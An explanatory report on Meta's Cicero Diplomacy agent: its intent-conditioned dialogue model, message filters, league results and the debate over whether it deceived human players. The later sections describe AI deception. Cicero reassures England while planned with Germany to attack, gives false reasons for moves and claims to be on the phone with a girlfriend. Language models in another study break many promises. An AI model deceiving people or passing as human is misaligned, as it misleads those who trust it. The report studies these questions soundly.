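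To deal with the lies, Brown and colleagues first trained a dialogue model without intents. They used it to estimate how likely each turn was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." They removed the 5 percent of turns they estimated were most likely to draw such a complaint, then trained an intent model on the rest to predict moves from conversations.

The intent model then labeled every message in the training data. To keep later changes of plan out of the labels, it was given the conversation only up to that message, followed by two invented messages in which both players said they had entered their orders. If England asks whether France wants support for its unit in Belgium, the label includes that support order, even if France turns the offer down in its next message. On a small hand-labeled test set, the labels matched the messages 97 percent of the time, compared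 with 77 percent for a simpler method.

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters. After pretraining on text from the internet, it trained on 40,408 games with dialogue, containing about 12.9 million messages. It learned to predict each message from the conversation, the state of the game and the intent label. During play, the planner supplies the intent. For example, when Cicero plays England, the model may write a request for French support if the plan is to take Belgium, or an offer of support if the plan is to help France take it.

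Cicero's own part of the intent is always the move it currently plans to make. For the listener's part, it considers moves that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, according to both the planner and a model of what people propose in such conversations. It then chooses the best one for itself. The proposal should therefore be one the listener might accept, either because the conversation already points that way or because the move is good for the listener too.

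This design favors honesty. Even when a human message was a lie, its label usually described the moves that the message implied, so the dialogue model learned to match words to moves. When the planner gives the model Cicero's real plan, it tends to write messages that are true at the time. But an honest message can reveal to an enemy which territory Cicero is about to attack. Messages based on hostile plans were also less reliable, because people rarely announce their attacks and the training data had few examples of such messages.

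Two expert players on the team rated messages that three versions of the dialogue model wrote for 126 game situations, without knowing which version wrote each one. The table shows the results before any filtering.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
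| Conversation, game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Access to the game state did the most to prevent false statements about the board, while the intents did more to keep messages consistent with the plan. The raters chose the situations because they were interesting, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary messages.

### Filtering the drafts

The dialogue model still made mistakes, so every draft message had to pass several filters. One filter was a set of 16 classifiers trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, such as those with a changed place name or a number that was off by one. It caught 83 percent of the nonsensical messages in a set of 362 that experts had labeled. It rejected 53 percent of the drafts in Cicero's tournament games.

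A second filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent. It rejected a draft if adding it to the conversation noticeably lowered the probability of Cicero's planned move. In tests it caught 65 percent of contradictory messages, but it also rejected 24 percent of the others. The 65 percent is a rough figure because only 20 of the 1,013 test messages, which came from an early version of the agent, contradicted the intent. Brown and colleagues also used this test set to choose the filter's threshold. At these rates, slightly under 1 percent of the messages that passed would have contradicted the plan, or about one per game at the rate Cicero sent them.

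The third filter was meant to prevent leaks. Cicero drafted eight messages, predicted how the listener would play after reading each one, and calculated the expected score of its own planned move against that play. If the highest and lowest scores differed enough, it discarded the three lowest-scoring drafts and chose at random from the rest. The team set the threshold to make this happen about 15 percent of the time. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62 percent of the time.

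The filters sometimes left Cicero with nothing to send. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player on the Cicero team. When Cicero planned a move that another player would dislike, he says, the filter for strategic value rejected all of its honest drafts, and Cicero stopped writing to that player. The published version of that filter removes only three drafts in eight, so the other filters or the model that controls when Cicero writes probably contributed to these silences.

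If Cicero was still working with the player, it often apologized the next turn for not having seen the message in time, presumably because people in the training games say this after a silence. The intent filter was not designed to catch such excuses, since it checks messages only against the moves planned for the current turn.

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 anonymous games between August 19 and October 13, 2022, in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took less than two hours. The 82 opponents did not know during the games that one of the players was a program. A team member later said the league included new players and people who had done well in other tournaments.

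Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, 1.8 times the 14.3 percent that an average player would get. Its six opponents shared the rest, so their average of 12.4 percent follows from Cicero's score. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Within the league, it also won an eight-game tournament that ranked 21 participants by the average of their best three games.

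These results show that Cicero was a strong player in this league, but not how much its conversation helped. The team did not test a version without dialogue, or one without intents, against people. Emily Dinan, one of the paper's corresponding authors, explained that people would probably have found such agents frustrating and quickly recognized them as programs. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined whether Cicero's success came from its language or its strategy.

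Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero occasionally contradicted its own plans or got facts about the game wrong. They suspected that it got away with these mistakes partly because turns were short and people make similar ones. The team originally aimed for games with 24-hour turns, but one such game can take months, so it could not have played enough of them. With more time, people write longer messages and can question a mistake, which may lead Cicero to make more.

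Cicero's planning also accounted only for a message's possible effect on the current turn's moves, not on the other player's trust later in the game. Because intents consisted only of moves, the planner had little control over whether Cicero asked a question, explained itself or revealed information for strategic reasons.

### Two answers from Lerer

On December 8, 2022, the team answered questions on Reddit through a shared account, MetaAI_Official, and signed with initials. In one answer signed "AL," Lerer wrote that Cicero can take suggestions from other players. It normally chooses from a list of plausible moves, but if someone proposes an unexpected one, it evaluates that move and plays it if it is good. This fits the method in the supplement, in which Cicero samples a move for itself and one for the other player before each round of planning, using a model that takes their conversation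 as input, and adds these to the moves under consideration.

When the Diplomacy project began, Lerer had guessed that the next challenge would be an agent that could read the rules of any game and play it at an intermediate level. He now thought this was possible within two to three years, or by the end of 2025, if people put substantial effort into it. He said it was still an open research question how to turn a written description of a game into a symbolic form that a program can use for planning.

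By October 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a method for that step. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and records of a few games played at random, and had it write the game as Python code. They tested the code against the records and sent any errors back to the model for correction. A standard search program then used the code to plan its moves. The method matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, four of which were invented for the test.

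This is good evidence that Lerer was right about the direction of progress. It does not show that the agent reached an intermediate human level, because Lehrach and colleagues compared it with another program, not people. The code may also be less reliable than it looks. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that code can correctly predict what happens in random games and still lead to bad play, partly because random games may never trigger a rare but important rule. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues used language models to invent search methods that work across more than 400 game environments, but still described playing any game from its rules alone as a challenge.

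A comparison with people was much less favorable. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and 106 people on 100 casual video games, with two minutes of play per game. The best model scored 8.5 percent of the human median, even though the games paused every second so the models could choose their actions. These games depend heavily on vision and timing, so they test more than the ability to understand rules. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

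### General language models in Diplomacy

General language models can now play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave them a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and three rounds of negotiation per turn. Each model they benchmarked played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Scores combined years survived, supply centers held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, and the lowest score was 29.4.

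The models often failed at the basics that Cicero's planner handled. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of their orders as invalid. Their play also depended on how their instructions were worded. Devstral-Small won nine games in ten as France when the instructions strongly encouraged attacking, compared with three in ten under the original instructions.

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether four models kept their promises, over eight games each. On average, the models broke between 35 and 51 percent of them. They broke promises to support another player's units most often, 66 to 76 percent of the time. Some of these failures may reflect incompetence rather than deceit, since the models had trouble writing valid support orders. Cicero's intents tied its messages to its moves, but nothing in this setup did that for the models tested. The experiments included neither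 human opponents nor Cicero, so they don't show whether any of these models could have matched Cicero's results in the blitz league.

Tying messages to moves may help a player win as well as stay honest. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, labeled eight negotiation tactics in human games from webDiplomacy, including compliments, apologies and reasoning. All eight correlated with gaining supply centers. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation, though it was only 0.24, and players who are doing well may simply have more moves to discuss. The language models in the study used a different mix of tactics from people, but training on human messages brought them closer.

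## Did Cicero deceive people, and what has Lerer said about it?

The team built Cicero to write its messages from moves it planned to make, yet critics who read its games accused it of lying and betrayal. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The economist Joel Sobel, who has proposed definitions of lying and deception for strategic games, says a speaker lies by making a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes is false. Deception depends on what the listener comes to believe, and it doesn't require a lie.

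Diplomacy players mislead one another in at least four ways. They promise moves they don't plan to make, make sincere promises but later change their plans without telling anyone, keep quiet about an attack, and give false reasons for their moves or false accounts of themselves. Cicero's design directly addressed only the first.

### What the team said about honesty

In the team's question session on Reddit in December 2022, Alexander Miller, signing as AM on the shared account MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents," though it may change its mind about moves it has discussed. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, agreed that it only ever "lied" by accident. He could see its plans as it played, and said that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. Noam Brown added that if Cicero decides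 to attack someone, it might "strategically withhold details of its plans from that player." Mike Lewis, another corresponding author of the *Science* paper, said separately that the team designed Cicero never to "intentionally backstab," but that it sometimes changes its mind.

According to these statements, Cicero doesn't make promises it doesn't mean, but it does drop plans and leave things out. The statements don't cover false reasons or false claims by Cicero about itself.

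Goff told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and that the language model had to overcome all the lying in its training data. As it became more truthful, it became more likely to tell players that it was about to attack them, and it still did better. He said it learned not to volunteer information but would "usually give an honest answer" to a specific question. He didn't say it always did, and Markus Zijlstra's account of Cicero going silent when its filters rejected every honest draft suggests that some questions got no answer.

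### Lerer's remark

In his one known comment on the subject, from late 2022, Lerer wrote that one reason Cicero did not use deception effectively, "and why we abandoned it," was that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying." He meant that it did not judge well how much a particular lie would hurt its chances of cooperating with the same player later. The comment circulates as a quotation, without the exchange it came from.

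The reasoning fits what is known of the planner, which judged messages only by their effect on the current turn. Suppose a lie would win Cicero a supply center now but lose it an ally's support for the next three years of the game. Such a planner would leave the lost support out of its calculation, so it would lie too often. Requiring honest messages is a crude but workable way to correct this.

The meaning of "abandoned" is less clear. The team may have built a version that lied on purpose, which could, for example, plan to attack Belgium but give the dialogue model a false intent to leave Belgium alone, so that the model would write a convincing promise. Or the team may have considered such a version and never built it. Lerer could also have meant the gradual removal of lies that the language model had learned from people, which is closer to what Goff described. The phrase "did not use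 deception effectively" suggests that some version tried to deceive, but that is an inference from a few words. The *Science* paper calls conditioning messages on the real plan a choice, which implies an alternative, though not necessarily one that the team tested.

Whatever Lerer meant, his reason is practical but differs from Goff's. Goff thinks lying is usually bad strategy, for people as well as programs. If he is right, a stronger Diplomacy agent should rarely lie, even when free to. Under Lerer's explanation, an agent that is better at estimating how much a lie would hurt it might find some lies worth telling.

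Little else by Lerer bears on the question. His signed answers in the Reddit session were about other topics. A Meta AI video caption describes "Andrew and Adam", presumably Goff and Lerer, discussing honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. No later public comment by Lerer on Cicero's honesty is known, including any reply to the critics who took up the question in 2023.

### The case against Cicero

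The best-known accusation comes from Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) in *AI Deception*, a survey published in *Patterns* in May 2024. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on what a system intended, so showing that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them would not be a complete defense. They draw three main examples from Cicero's games.

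In the example that Park and colleagues call premeditated deception, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, then promised to help England defend itself if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero made the promise to England after planning the attack with Germany.

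This is the most serious of the three, because it looks like a promise that Cicero never meant to keep. But the order of the messages doesn't quite prove that. Cicero replanned after every message it sent or received, so it could have briefly leaned toward helping England and then switched back. The filter for messages that contradicted the plan may also have missed this one. By the team's test figures, roughly one such message per game got through, or about 40 over the league. Finding a few is consistent with those figures, but not with any claim that Cicero never said what it didn't plan to do. It's also possible that the mismatch arose because an intent made only of moves can't properly represent a promise to help *if* someone attacks.

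In the second example, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains from Turkey and then turn on Austria. The team had already admitted that Cicero could break an agreement, and the messages alone don't show whether it was sincere when it made this one. Its explanation is harder to defend, because the planner passed moves to the dialogue model but not the reasons for them. Any reason Cicero gave was therefore the dialogue model's guess at what a person would say in its place.

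A viewer of another recorded game noticed a similar problem. Cicero, playing Turkey, told a human player that it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support his attack on Rumania. Cicero was already supporting that attack from Bulgaria, so the fleet wasn't needed. It did make the move, but the reason it gave was false or at least confused.

In the third example, Cicero made a false statement about itself rather than about its moves. Its servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the reply may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human. None of the team's statements about honesty covers this example. Cicero most likely said it because people in the training games make such excuses, and no filter compared its statements about itself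 with the facts.

Cicero's logged intents could settle part of this. If Cicero already planned to attack when it reassured England, the reassurance was false. If it had briefly switched to a plan without the attack, it later dropped that plan. Logs of the rejected drafts would also show whether the filters tended to keep misleading messages when these helped Cicero. But the intents can't show whether Cicero meant a promise about a later turn, and they have no bearing on its claim about a girlfriend.

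### Can honest parts make a deceptive whole?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had raised a more general objection within days of Cicero's announcement in November 2022. He argued that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property," meaning that an agent can be honest in every message and still betray anyone who trusts it. For example, an agent might have two honest messages to choose from, one of which tends to lead to positions where betrayal would improve its score. If the agent maximizes its expected score, it may learn to prefer that message, even though no part of it ever plans a betrayal.

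Gwern wasn't sure that this described Cicero, and part of his argument doesn't apply because it assumes that Cicero was trained end to end, so that the payoff from a later betrayal could shape what it said. The dialogue model learned by imitating people, and the self-play games had no messages, so Cicero was never rewarded for a promise that set up a betrayal several turns later. The objection is stronger over a shorter timescale. Of the moves the listener might plausibly make, Cicero proposed the one that was best for itself, and one of its filters discarded drafts that would lead the listener to play in ways that hurt Cicero. Both steps selected messages that were useful to Cicero, even though each message was supposed to match a real plan.

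*We Need to Talk About Cicero*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that Cicero "gamed" a rule full of loopholes. That seems too strong, since the word suggests that training rewarded Cicero for finding the loopholes. The rule applied only to one message at one moment, and nothing made Cicero keep its plan afterward or tell anyone that the plan had changed.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses "lies" for an AI's falsehoods that are "actively selected for," which avoids having to decide what a program believes. By this test, the story about the girlfriend is probably not a lie, since it seems to be plain imitation. The reassurance to England might be one, if the filters favored it because it kept England's fleet out of the way.

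### Counting lies

*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, comes closer to showing how often Cicero misled people than three striking examples do. They ran 24 games, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the human players knew in advance that they would face a program.

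People labeled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. The researchers told them to count broken commitments, lies about third parties, hedging about an alliance and anything else that felt deceptive. Cicero couldn't be asked for such labels, so to compare it with people, the researchers used a language parser to extract promised moves from messages and checked them against the orders that players finally submitted. They also recorded what each player planned before negotiations began, and counted a player as persuaded if the player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in that plan.

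| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its word less often than people did and was about half as good at persuading them. This is hard to reconcile with Peter Park's view, quoted by the Missoula Current, that Cicero had become "a master of deception." Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous."

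The rates of broken commitments are rough, however. Only 51 percent of the cases the method flagged were real, and it missed 29 percent of the real ones. It covered only specific moves and went back only one message, so it would miss a broken alliance or a plot like the one against England. It also counted a promise as broken whether or not the sender had meant it. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents, but they used them to measure persuasion rather than to check whether its promises were sincere.

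People's impressions were even less reliable. They marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. But of the 162 messages between people that recipients took for lies, only five were actually lies. So the higher figure for Cicero reflects suspicion of a player people knew was a program more than it reflects Cicero's honesty. People also lied to Cicero more often. They labeled 273 of their messages to it as lies, or about 5 percent, compared with 45 of their messages to one another, or about 2 percent.

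Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so an average player in its place would have won about 14. To see how much conversation contributed, the researchers ran another 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best condition, messages about moves, added about 0.2 supply centers, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Talking made little or no measurable difference, but the listeners were copies of Cicero, which was the hardest listener to persuade. The result could be different against people, who might refuse to work with a silent player.

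### Players who were not told

In the original league, the researchers did not tell players which of their games included an AI, because people who know about the program play differently. That omission was the researchers' and is separate from anything Cicero said. According to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis in Communications of the ACM, only one player suspected Cicero of being a bot. Players in the 2024 study soon became fairly good at identifying it. Their F-score, which penalizes both missed bots and false accusations, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end.

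Secrecy also helped Cicero win. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has played Diplomacy, pointed out in *On the Diplomacy AI* that people hesitate to betray a human opponent because a human may spend the rest of the game on revenge. Cicero rarely took revenge, but opponents who thought it was human were still wary of betraying it. Mowshowitz based much of this on a video of a man who knew he was playing six copies of Cicero and did better once he realized they wouldn't punish him. One of the *Science* paper's authors replied that the team had built Cicero for anonymous games with a large pool of players, and that the video was only a demonstration.

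Players often chat after a Diplomacy game, and Cicero's researchers considered having a person write its side of the conversation. They decided against it because, as Goff said on MetaAI_Official, every solution "felt like we'd be faking it." Park and colleagues propose stricter legal limits, including "bot-or-not" laws that would require people to be told when they are dealing with an AI.

### How AI safety researchers reacted

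In November 2022 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked on Twitter whether everyone could agree not to train AI to play Diplomacy with negotiation at a superhuman level. The game is known for manipulation and betrayal, which made it an obvious one to avoid for people with his concerns. Gwern considered the research among the worse things to work on, with few realistic benefits, though far from the most harmful. He thought the main news was that Meta had bothered to do it at all.

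Mowshowitz was calmer, writing that Cicero would break its word whenever that was to its advantage but didn't mislead on purpose. He called the lack of deliberate deception a serious weakness at key moments, since an opponent who knew about it could ask Cicero for its plans every turn. He found some parts of the result surprisingly good and others surprisingly poor, and on balance he hardly changed his views about AI.

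Commenters on his post disagreed. One compared Cicero to the computer players in the game Civilization, which may attack despite a peace treaty, and thought it made little sense to call this deception. Another was less worried by the program than by Meta's talk of "cooperation," which seemed to hide the deception. In a separate discussion, a commenter argued that people who were more alarmed by Cicero than by the steady progress of general language models had their priorities wrong. That judgment has held up well, since the general models that Duffy and colleagues tested at Diplomacy often broke their promises, although nobody had trained them for the game.

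Wongkamjan and colleagues later turned part of Cicero into a lie detector for human players in *Should I Trust You?* (2025). In their example, a weak Austria asks its ally Italy for a favor that would let Austria take Trieste. Italy may agree out of habit because the request comes from a friend. The detector translates the request into moves, then uses Cicero's value function to compare what happens if both sides keep the deal with what happens if Austria breaks it. It estimates how attractive the offer looks to Italy ("bait"), how badly Italy would do if Austria broke the deal ("switch") and how much Austria would gain ("edge"). A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the conversation to decide whether the offer is deceptive. It flagged far fewer honest messages as deceptive than a language model doing the same task.
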